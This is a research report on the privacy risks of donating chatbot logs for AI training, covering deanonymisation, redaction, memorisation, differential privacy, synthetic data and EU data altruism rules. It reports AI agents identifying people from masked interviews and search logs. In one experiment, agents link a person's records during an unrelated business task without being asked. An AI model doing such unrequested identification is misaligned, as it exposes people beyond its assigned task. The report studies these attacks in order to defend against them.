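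These weaknesses matter most for open models. A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers and prevent outsiders from changing the weights, but anyone can compress or retrain a downloaded model. The experiments mostly removed books, news and facts that the models had learned thoroughly, whereas a chat seen once in post-training may leave a much fainter trace. The chat would then be harder to extract, but its removal would also be harder to prove.

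A 2025 method by Bruce Lee and colleagues is more robust. After unlearning, they add noise to a copy of the model's weights and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers, so that less of the hidden knowledge carries over. In their tests, the resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one fully retrained on filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much compute. That could save a lot of compute in pre-training, but it is hardly worth the added uncertainty for a donation project that can simply repeat its post-training.

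None of these methods affects weights that people have already downloaded. The project can take down the old release and publish a new one, but it can't make anyone switch. It could give donors more time to change their minds by holding each chat privately for a few months before publishing it or training on it. ShareLM gives them 24 hours. A few months would give the woman time to show the chat to her brother. Once the holding period ends, the project can promise to leave the chat out of future releases, but it can't promise to get it back.

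## Can donors be identified from their conversations?

Donors who can't withdraw their chats should know beforehand whether a stranger could identify them. Suppose a tenant donates a year of conversations and a program removes the names. The program may miss her landlord's surname, and the remaining text may suggest that she is a nurse in her thirties, although she never says so. Someone may then compare these details with a hospital's staff page and conclude that she is a particular nurse. Even if the project never publishes her chats, a model trained on them may repeat parts of them.

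Researchers have studied these risks unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training data that models memorise or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with inferring people's traits, gathering scattered public facts about them, or leaks through AI agents. The neglected risks matter more for a project that publishes its logs, because anyone can download the text without having to extract it from a model.

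### What redaction leaves behind

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to label the 1.24 million messages that donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had written to ChatGPT. The model flagged personal information in 34.5% of them, most often about work and education, habits or mood. About 2% of the flagged messages contained a personal identifier and another 1.9% contained account credentials, together more than 16,000 messages. The flagged messages were spread almost evenly over time, with 52% in the first half of the average donor's history, so deleting the oldest chats wouldn't make a history safe.

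Zaman and Hoque analysed these histories after a program had replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders. Llama still classed 632 conversations (one in 280) as containing a direct clinical identifier, such as a medical record number, and about 3,300 as naming a hospital, clinic or doctor. Some of these labels may be wrong, although the researchers agreed with 94% of the 200 they checked. The average donor gave 169 conversations, so the share of donors with a clinical identifier in at least one conversation could be much higher than one in 280.

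The donated archives also contained notes about users that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved for use in later chats. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 of these entries for 766 donors, who had asked for fewer than 5% of them. Llama classed 41% as containing health information, but it gave 82% the lowest risk score, so many can't have been very revealing. One of the most revealing, which the researchers disguised with invented details, recorded that a 52-year-old ran a family farm and attended a local programme for severe depression. A neighbour could recognise the farmer from that one sentence, while in the chats the same facts might be hundreds of messages apart. A donation project should show donors these entries separately or leave them out.

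### What a reader can infer

*Inferential Privacy Leakage* also tested what a model could infer about donors who hadn't described themselves. The researchers removed messages in which the 1,057 donors stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had Llama guess three traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a guess is right with what share of each group the model finds, and have a maximum of 1.

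| Trait | Llama's guesses | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When Llama settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the donor's messages. The result for country is less surprising given that most Brazilians write in Portuguese and that the filter didn't target signs of place, so a mention of a local currency could stay in.

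Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical skill as a sign that someone was male or Western. It correctly classified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and it placed many Pakistani donors in the United States or Britain. Inference can therefore harm donors by exposing some and describing others falsely.

### How ordinary details single out one person

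Millions of people share a donor's country and gender, but a few more details can narrow the search quickly. If the details are independent of one another, the expected number of people who fit all of them is

$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where $N$ is the number of people to start with and each $p$ is the share who fit one detail. Suppose the tenant lives in a city of 600,000 adults. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, 12,000 people remain. If one in 1,000 plays in a brass band, 12 remain, and if one in 30 grew up in Portugal, the expected number is 0.4. Anyone who fits all three details is probably the tenant. Real details are rarely independent (her hospital may have its own band), so this is only a rough guide.

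None of these details is a name, so a program that masks names would leave all three in the text. To identify her, a stranger would need public pages that mention her job, her band and her childhood, but her landlord could do it without them because he already knows about the boiler. The studies of transcripts and chats below test whether strangers can identify someone using a search engine, so they may understate the risk from people who know the donor.

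Two data releases in 2006 made this problem famous. In August, AOL published about 20 million web searches by roughly 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly through her searches for local services and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it. In October, Netflix published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers for its Netflix Prize contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could nearly always find that subscriber's record, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

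Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm for this, and the reporters had to follow clues by hand. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both cases with AI agents given only plain-language instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent had to find one subscriber among 1,000 from two ratings, after the researchers had changed some of the star values and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. An agent running on GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 algorithm.

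That comparison slightly favors the agent, because the 2008 method accepted date differences of only up to 14 days. With a limit of 21 days, it succeeded 60.2% of the time. Another agent, running on Claude 4.5, succeeded 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With four ratings, however, both agents beat the older method. GPT-5 reached 94.8% and Claude 97.3%, while the older method reached 91.8% at best. With eight, all three exceeded 97%, so the agents' advantage appears mainly when there is little information. Finding the right person among all 480,000 subscribers would be harder than finding them among 1,000.

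For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues removed the histories of people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 histories with repeated searches for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying someone this way also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or legal disputes. These people searched twenty years ago, when nobody could have warned them about AI agents, and today's donors can't know what tools will exist in 2046.

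### Why the identification rates differ so much

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. The interviews resemble donated chats because participants typed their answers to a chatbot that asked follow-up questions. Several teams have since tried to identify the participants.

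Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication. An AI agent linked six of these interviews to specific works. Some were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. For works with several authors, the agent narrowed the search to a few people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

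Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told participants that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

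In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent identified nine, named the wrong person for two and gave no name for the other 22. Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of six scientists from the same collection. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Li published any names, so readers can't tell whether their two groups of six overlap.

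Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43 (3.4%). To measure success against known answers, they also built 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model wrote the interviews using facts from those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty recruited judges couldn't tell a sample of these interviews from real ones. The five best AI systems identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people.

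| Study | Interviews tried | Identified | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 (25%) | Compared interview and publication by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%) | Judged each match by hand |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Same person in at least three of four runs |
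| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | 822 people with public profiles | 47.0–48.3% for the best systems | Known identities |

Much of the difference comes from who was in the sample. Li's six are 4.8% of all 125 scientists and Lermen and colleagues' nine are 7.2%, both much closer to 3.4%. Wen and Li's real interviews also include 1,000 people from the general workforce, most of whom presumably have no publications for an agent to find. Wen and Li found a higher rate among the scientists than in the other groups.

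The synthetic interviews were based on unusually public people, who had all put their identity and work online, so there was always something to find. Even among them, the systems confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's field, university and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Lermen and colleagues also tested unusually public people. Their agent identified 67% of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, but all of them had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which the researchers hid for the test. People who link to their profiles probably take less care to stay anonymous elsewhere.

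Anthropic didn't publish a list of participants, so nobody outside the company can confirm the matches in the real interviews. A careful reader can be fairly sure of a match when an interview and a thesis agree on the method, the timing and the jargon. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a system can make the same mistake three times. The system can also miss people, and Wen and Li used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for nearly all of this work. The true number could be above or below 43.

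A low average identification rate wouldn't protect the donors who are easy to identify. In the synthetic interviews, names that the six best systems marked as high-confidence were correct 89% to 97% of the time. Someone who didn't care which donors they exposed could ignore the uncertain matches. Refusals by AI companies would not prevent this, since two of the five best systems run on open models. Three open models could name 15% to 28% of the people from their training alone, without searching the web.

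False matches can hurt people who never donated anything. In cases where a system's search found the right person but the system settled on someone else, it named a specific individual 82% of the time. If the chats contained a confession about work or health, that individual could have trouble proving they hadn't written it.

### Does masking names help?

Wen and Li tested the standard precaution, masking the names of people, places and organisations with a common program, on 143 synthetic interviews. Masking lowered the average identification rate for a single system from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one of 12 systems still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. That figure isn't an estimate of how many donors would be identifiable after masking, because the researchers had picked only interviews that at least one system could identify before masking, and they counted a success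 by any of the 12.

Masking therefore helped a little. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, partly because the researchers had already removed the most obvious identifiers. The remaining identifying details were in ordinary wording, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it took, which a program that looks for names does not remove. Other protections remove or alter such passages, but they damage the text more.

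### From interviews to chats

No study here measures how many ordinary chat donors a stranger could identify. The interviews asked people to describe their work, which makes them easier to trace than chats about recipes, but each interview is only one conversation. A donor's full history may contain hundreds, and a stranger could combine details from different chats.

Ko and colleagues ran a small test on real ChatGPT logs from their own group. A model picked 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths before giving all 30 to an agent together. The agent correctly named one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of career events. The success rate isn't one in 30, because one person may have written several of the conversations, and the researchers didn't know how many of the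 group's members (at most 12) had contributed. The test shows that masked chats can identify someone, but the person identified again had a public research record.

An agent may also identify people when nobody asks it to. In another experiment by Ko and colleagues, agents received two tables of ten records each, one without names, that had exactly one person in common. When the task was an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Matching records in such small tables is far easier than searching the web, but a researcher who asked an agent to compare donated chats with a list of survey participants could be given a donor's name without asking for it.

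The risk of identification grows over time. Li points out that some scientists described papers that had not yet been published, and each new publication could make another interview traceable. Similarly, a chat that is safe when a donor checks it may become traceable to her later if she changes jobs and her new employer posts her biography.

### What a trained model can leak

A project could keep the logs private and release only a model trained on them. Outsiders could then learn about donors only through the model, for example by membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. Someone has to have the text already, or a good guess at it, but the result can still reveal something new about the donor. If a project collected chats only from people with depression, proof that a woman's chat was included would reveal her illness.

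The risk depends on how developers use the preference data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It measured how often a membership test would rank a preference pair from the training data above one from outside it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the rate was 93% with DPO and 52% with PPO.

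DPO trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, while in PPO only the reward model learns from them directly. The gap nearly disappeared with pairs of film reviews, where the test scored 0.56 for DPO and 0.51 for PPO. Feng and colleagues think this is because writing positive reviews was so easy that the model could do it without learning much from individual pairs. Their theory also suggests that smaller datasets carry more risk, which is a concern for a donation project with a few thousand pairs. The test is still in use two years later, for example in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026).

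Pappu, Porter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text, in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They trained small Google models to complete code, using some examples with invented file paths that contained people's names. The finished model rarely memorised data used only to train the reward model. It was more likely to memorise preference data when trained on it directly, through a method related to DPO. Most examples memorised while learning by imitation stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

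Both results support training a reward model on donated preferences and keeping it private, which conflicts with the case for publishing it alongside the logs. The reward model is trained directly on the donors' preference pairs, so a project would need to test it for leaks before releasing it.

A successful guess doesn't always mean that a model has leaked something. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that outsiders can often guess from public information alone which of two replies a person preferred. Anyone who read the tenant's remark about getting on well with her landlord would guess that she chose the friendly letter. The researchers therefore measure only how much the guesses improve once a model has trained on the preferences. As a similar precaution, Pappu and colleagues checked whether a model that had never seen an example would complete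 it the same way.

Newer work suggests that open models reproduce more of their alignment data than earlier tests detected. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered many close copies of training examples from OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They estimate that comparing texts letter by letter misses at least nine-tenths of such copies. They also found that another model reproduced exact questions from its reinforcement learning stage, which surprised them because that stage doesn't train a model to repeat questions. Donated requests used in reinforcement learning might therefore leak too.

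The researchers were studying whether competitors could copy valuable data, though, and did not measure leaks of personal details. They counted a mathematics question as a copy even if some answer options had changed. Such changes matter to a donor because a copy of the tenant's chat with a different street, job and landlord wouldn't expose her.

Later training can bring out details that a model has memorised but seldom reveals. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that three models leaked more of their memorised email addresses after extra training on facts that contained no personal information. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, leaked the most. A donation project could therefore test its open model, find no leaks and release it, and another developer could then make it reveal a donor's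 email address by training it on harmless data.

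## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Masking names leaves many donors identifiable, so a project needs stronger protections. It can help donors remove details before they upload their chats, rewrite the chats on its own server, add noise during training, or restrict what it releases. The earlier a protection is applied, the less donors have to trust the project, because details removed before the upload can't leak from the project's systems. Later protections usually leave more of the text available for training.

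### On the donor's device

For their study of AI companions, Zhang and colleagues built a browser extension that let donors reread their chats and black out passages on their own computers. But the average donor donated almost 2,000 messages, more than most people would reread carefully.

People also overlook many sensitive details. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) gave ten people tasks that involved sensitive material. Without help, eight showed no sign of thinking about protecting it. When a panel warned them about sensitive details, four removed some by hand before sending, mostly obvious ones at the top or bottom of a document.

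Indirect clues are harder to notice. In *Beyond PII*, 240 Americans read short comments, each of which let a language model infer one trait, such as age or occupation. They identified the trait only slightly better than chance. Even after the researchers told them the trait, their rewrites hid it in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT's rewrites worked more often. Most participants reworded the comment but kept the facts, which worked worst, while making the facts vaguer worked better. Donors would have nobody to tell them which trait to hide, so they might do worse on similar text.

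Software that flags personal details can help people remove them. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group couldn't edit their transcripts, another could edit freely, and a third could edit and also saw personal details highlighted, with suggested replacements such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The suggestions significantly reduced the personal details, with no significant loss in the relevance or clarity of the answers. People who edited freely sometimes added new personal details as they elaborated. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a donor's sense of control is a poor guide to whether she has removed the right details.

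The highlighting program will miss some details too. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model made for this task, scores only 0.58 on *RedactionBench* (2026). *RedactionBench* also notes that each redaction model uses its own list of what counts as personal and does best on its own benchmark, so a project should test the program on chats like those its donors share.

Redaction also affects training, because a model that learns from thousands of letters addressed to a placeholder may start writing placeholders itself. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) found that programs trained to recognise names in redacted text did poorly on ordinary text. It proposes having a small model on the donor's device replace names with realistic substitutes. "John Smith" would become "Marcus Chen" throughout, so the text would still make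 sense. However, this changes only the names, and other details, such as being a nurse who plays in a brass band, could still identify someone.

### On the project's server

A large model can rewrite a chat more thoroughly than one that runs on a donor's laptop, but the project then has to receive the original chat. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues proposed having a language model guess the writer's traits, rewrite the passages that revealed them, and repeat. In their tests, this protected privacy better than a commercial anonymiser and kept the text more useful.

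The tenant was probably the only one of her city's 600,000 adults who was a nurse, played in a brass band and had grown up in Portugal. A rewriter could change these details to "works shifts", "plays an instrument" and "grew up abroad". If these describe one adult in six, one in ten and one in five respectively, and are independent, 2,000 of the city's adults match all three.

These changes remove nothing useful from a letter about a boiler. If she had asked how to practise the cornet without disturbing her neighbours, the rewrite would have removed the point of her question. People who ask about a rare disease have the same problem, because the disease is both the identifying detail and the subject of the chat.

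Summaries remove more. Zhang and colleagues had Llama, running on their own server, summarise each chat before GPT-4o classified it, and human annotators agreed with 97% of the summaries they checked. Summaries are therefore good enough for finding out what people talk about, but they are much less useful for training, because "the user wanted a friendlier letter" leaves out the stern letter and the words the tenant objected to. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, also discards topics that too few users share. This protects people with unusual problems but hides those problems from developers looking for mistakes.

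None of these methods is guaranteed to work. A rewriter can remove only the clues that it detects or its designers anticipate, and a future model may detect others.

### Noise during training

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever method they use. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes random noise, $D$ a dataset, $D'$ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and $S$ any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

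$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, is small, training would produce nearly the same range of models with or without the record. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular chat was in the training data. If we ignore $\delta$, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.97% when it is 8. An $\varepsilon$ of 8, which is common in research, therefore gives only a weak formal guarantee, although known attacks usually reveal much less than the limit allows.

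At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, calculates how each record would change the model's weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, adds up the changes and adds random noise. No record can shift the total by more than the limit, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Anything people make from the trained model has the same protection, as long as they don't go back to the data.

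### One conversation or one person

Suppose the tenant donates 200 conversations, less than half the average in InVivoGPT, and the project protects each of them at $\varepsilon = 1$. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, give the limit for datasets that differ in $k$ records:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{j\varepsilon}$$

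With 200 conversations, the first factor is $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit this high rules out practically nothing. The second term makes the limit useless even sooner. If $\delta$ is one in a million, that term exceeds 1 once a donor has given 15 conversations. The formula describes the worst case, so the model may reveal very little about her, but the project can't promise that. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that many training methods assume each person contributed one record.

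To give the tenant a total budget of 1 by this route, the project would have to protect each conversation at 0.005. That would destroy nearly all the information in a vote between two answers. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes randomised response, which sends the true vote with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and the opposite vote otherwise. A donor's own device could do this. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it sends the true vote 73% of the time. If 70% of true votes favour the friendlier answer, about 59% of the reported votes will too, and the project can estimate the original 70% from them. At 0.005, the device sends the true vote only 50.1% of the time. The reported votes would then split 50.05% to 49.95%, and the project would need about four million of them to be reasonably sure there was a majority.

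*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this scheme, the estimate can get worse as each person gives more votes. The paper's own method averages the influence of all a person's votes before adding noise, so its estimate improves with more votes per person. But it protects only the votes and treats the requests and answers as public, and in donated chats that text is usually the most sensitive part.

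Protecting the text as well requires treating everything from one donor as a single record. The program combines the changes from all 200 conversations, limits their total size once, and adds enough noise to hide the whole contribution. This protects the donor, but it requires many participants. According to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), performance can drop sharply when there are few users, and studies commonly use about 100,000. InVivoGPT and the four-country study both had far fewer.

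A smaller project could accept only five conversations per donor, which would also help against poisoning. Protecting each conversation at 0.2 would then give a total budget of 1, with far less noise than 0.005 requires.

Even a privacy guarantee for each donor doesn't protect everything in the chats. If fifty tenants complain about the same landlord by name, the model may still learn his name, because it appears in many donors' chats.

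### What the noise costs

In experiments that protect one record at a time, the loss in performance depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers a program can check. At a privacy budget of 8, the model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a test of common sense. On one of the mathematics tests, the noise for a privacy budget of 1 lowered the score by at most another 1.2 points. These results apply better to donated requests with checkable answers than to complaints about tone.

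Noise interferes more with learning facts that appear only once or twice. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products it had never encountered. They then had it write about those products and checked its statements. Without noise, 37.7% were correct, compared with 33.8% at a privacy budget of 16 and 31.6% at a budget of 8. The model scored 32.9% before it was trained on the articles. At a budget of 8, it had therefore learned nothing measurable about the products, yet it still wrote confidently about them.

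Differential privacy has a serious drawback for data donation, because it works by hiding what only one record contains. A model should still learn a preference that thousands of donors share, such as a dislike of long answers, despite the added noise. But if one tenant corrects the deadline for challenging an eviction in her city, the model probably won't learn the correction. A project that wants such corrections should have someone check them and add the confirmed facts to the training data separately, without the chat.

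Instead of training on private data directly, a project can use it to produce synthetic data and release that. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaced real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M with synthetic ones. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated whole conversations, using 2,000 WildChat logs as the private data. The model that generated the conversations had no access to the logs. It received only a noisy score for how closely each conversation resembled them, and was trained to raise that score.

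Xu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the synthetic chats and measured how often it correctly predicted the next piece of text in real ones. It was right 45.0% of the time at a budget of 1, compared with 33.0% when the writing model had no guidance from the logs and 51.0% when GPT-2 trained on real logs without noise. Removing the noise from the scores raised accuracy only to 45.3%, so nearly all the loss relative to real logs came from using synthetic chats. This test shows that the synthetic chats resemble real ones, but it doesn't show whether they contain the right complaints.

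*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes a method that works directly on preferences. It represents each private pair as the numerical difference between the chosen and rejected answers, sorts the pairs into five groups that reflect similar preferences, and trains a small private reward model for each group. A chatbot then writes five answers to each request in a public set. A reward model, picked at random with probability proportional to its group's size, selects the best and worst answers to form a synthetic pair.

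They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the synthetic pairs, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data. At a privacy budget of 2, the model won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 37.0% for private training on the real pairs and 38.7% for ordinary training on them. The synthetic data can hardly contain more of the crowdworkers' judgement than the real data does, so much of the advantage must come from better-written answers. A model trained only to imitate the chosen synthetic answers won 55.2%, and training on the pairs added only 1.3 points.

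The choice of chatbot also mattered a lot. In a test with OpenAssistant data, another model won 86.5% of comparisons when one chatbot wrote the synthetic answers and 51.7% when a different one did. Private training on the real data gave 54.9%. Gao and Yang report that their method still wins when both sides use the same requests or the same chatbot. The private preferences therefore seem to help, but the headline scores overstate how much.

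The table shows the effect of noise alone, with each experiment's method otherwise unchanged.

| Training data | Budget | Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real WildChat logs (Xu and colleagues) | 1 | Next piece of text predicted | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Synthetic chats (Xu and colleagues) | 1 | Next piece of text predicted | 45.3% | 45.0% |
| Real preference pairs (Gao and Yang) | 2 | Comparisons won | 38.7% | 37.0% |
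| Synthetic preference pairs (Gao and Yang) | 2 | Comparisons won | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| Wikipedia articles (Ramesh and colleagues) | 8 | Statements correct | 37.7% | 31.6% |

Synthetic data also protected better against an actual attack. Gao and Yang ran a membership test on a model trained with OpenAssistant's real pairs. The test ranked a training pair above an unseen one 73.5% of the time without noise and 70.2% of the time with noise at a budget of 4. With synthetic pairs, the figure was about 51%, close to chance.

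A precaution that needs less compute is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that it reduced privacy risks about as well as private training. This is an experimental result with no guarantee, so a better attack could overturn it.

### Who gets access to the logs

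If a project wants developers to work with the donors' own words, it can still control how they get access.

| Type of access | Where the text is | What developers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anywhere | Train on it, relabel it and look for errors | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Vetted access | With approved teams | The same, within an agreement | A team may leak or misuse its copy |
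| Secure environment | On the project's computers | Run programs there and take out approved results | Trained weights are hard to inspect |
| Federated training | With the donors, or organisations they trust | Send out a model and combine the updates | High cost, and the updates can leak |

Vetted access keeps out casual snoops and gives the project someone to hold responsible. But once a team has its own copy of the data, the project depends on that team's honesty and computer security. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* calls this loss of control the copy problem and argues that it keeps most of the world's data out of AI training. The project also needs staff to judge applications, and a small developer without university backing may not qualify.

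In a secure environment, developers send their programs to the data instead of receiving copies, and the project checks the results before they leave. Checking a table of averages is easy, but nobody can read billions of model weights and see whether they contain the tenant's street. The project would need to require differential privacy, test each model for leaks, or both. It would also have to pay for the computers that do the training.

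In federated training, the logs stay where they are. Each device or organisation receives the current model, trains it on its own logs and sends only the changes to the model back to a central server, which averages them. Google has trained the word suggestions for its phone keyboard this way. A chatbot with billions of parameters is too large for most donors' phones, so a more realistic version would have a few universities or housing charities each hold some of the logs.

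The changes can reveal the text that produced them, so federated training also needs encryption that shows the server only the total, or differential privacy, or both. Changes from different groups of donors can also conflict. OpenMined cites a 2018 test on handwritten digits in which accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.3% when each participant held different kinds of digits. That task is too simple to predict how much performance a chatbot would lose.

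OpenMined wants donors to keep control after training too. It proposes a model that would hold common knowledge, such as grammar, and look up everything else in sources whose owners could withdraw at any time. OpenMined admits that several of its assumptions still need testing. It also objects to open weights because whoever downloads a model controls its use, so a project for open models would have to give up that control.

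### Keeping the logs closed

A project could also keep the logs private and publish a reward model or synthetic pairs, so that developers could use the donors' preferences without reading their chats. Gao and Yang's reward models suit this approach because each one applies just 20 numbers to a compressed description of the text. A model that small can hardly store a chat, but it also can't learn much about, for example, when a tenant wants a stern letter. A larger reward model could learn more but would need stronger protection.

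Outsiders would have to take much more on trust. They couldn't check whether donors had agreed to each use, whether the project had deleted withdrawn chats, or whether a few people had supplied most of the complaints. They also couldn't find labelling mistakes, such as treating a justified refusal as a bad answer. With synthetic chats, they also couldn't tell whether a complaint reflected what donors had written or the chatbot had made it up.

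Even the privacy claim would be hard to confirm. An outsider can attack the published model and may show that it leaks more than the stated budget allows. But as Zhao and colleagues note, such tests set only a lower limit on leakage, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. To confirm the guarantee, someone has to check the mathematics, the program and how the project ran it. Publishing the code alone isn't enough. Karnam and colleagues released theirs without InVivoGPT's chats, so others can read the method but can't repeat the analysis.

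Closed logs also lose value as methods improve. Since 2024, researchers have found several new ways to learn from users' complaints, which they could test on WildChat because its text was public. Someone with only a reward model can't relabel the conversations or measure how much users' reactions added to an AI labeller's judgement.

A project could reduce these problems by letting independent auditors into its secure environment and publishing figures on who donated, how much and about what. It could also ask some donors to release individual chats they had just reread, so outsiders could compare the text with the reward model's scores. Outsiders could find labelling errors this way, but they couldn't tell whether the reward model represents everyone else, because the donors who release chats may differ from the rest.

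## What does health-data donation teach?

If a project keeps its logs closed, donors have to trust whoever holds the logs. Health researchers have worked this way for decades, and some of their failures happened even though the data was legally collected and contained no names.

### A European label with few takers

The EU tried to create trustworthy data holders by law. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, a non-profit that collects data for the general interest can register with a national authority, call itself a recognised data altruism organisation and use a common logo. Registration is voluntary, so a project could collect chats without it as long as it followed the GDPR.

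A recognised organisation must be independent of any business and keep its altruism work separate from its other activities. It has to tell donors what it will use the data for, make withdrawal easy and publish a yearly report. It must also record who received the data, when and for what purpose. In Austria, the organisation applies to the Federal Chancellery through an online form, according to the Austrian Business Service Portal's *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, says donors can receive compensation only for the costs of making their data available.

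These rules suit a closed archive better than a public dataset, which anyone can download anonymously. The permitted purposes are also a problem. CTU's *Data altruism*, a page by the Czech telecoms regulator, lists health care, climate, mobility, official statistics, public services, policy making and scientific research in the general interest. Training an open model might count as research, but a licence that lets anyone use the chats for any purpose goes well beyond that list.

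The Act also provided for a rulebook on security and technical standards, and for a common European consent form, which would have saved each project from writing its own. The Commission gave up on the rulebook in May 2025, when only one organisation had registered, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). It was Datalog, a Barcelona non-profit that lets people and organisations donate data about city life. In July 2026, the Spanish government's open data site still described Datalog as one of the pioneers on the register, but did not say how many others had joined (datos.gob.es, 2026).

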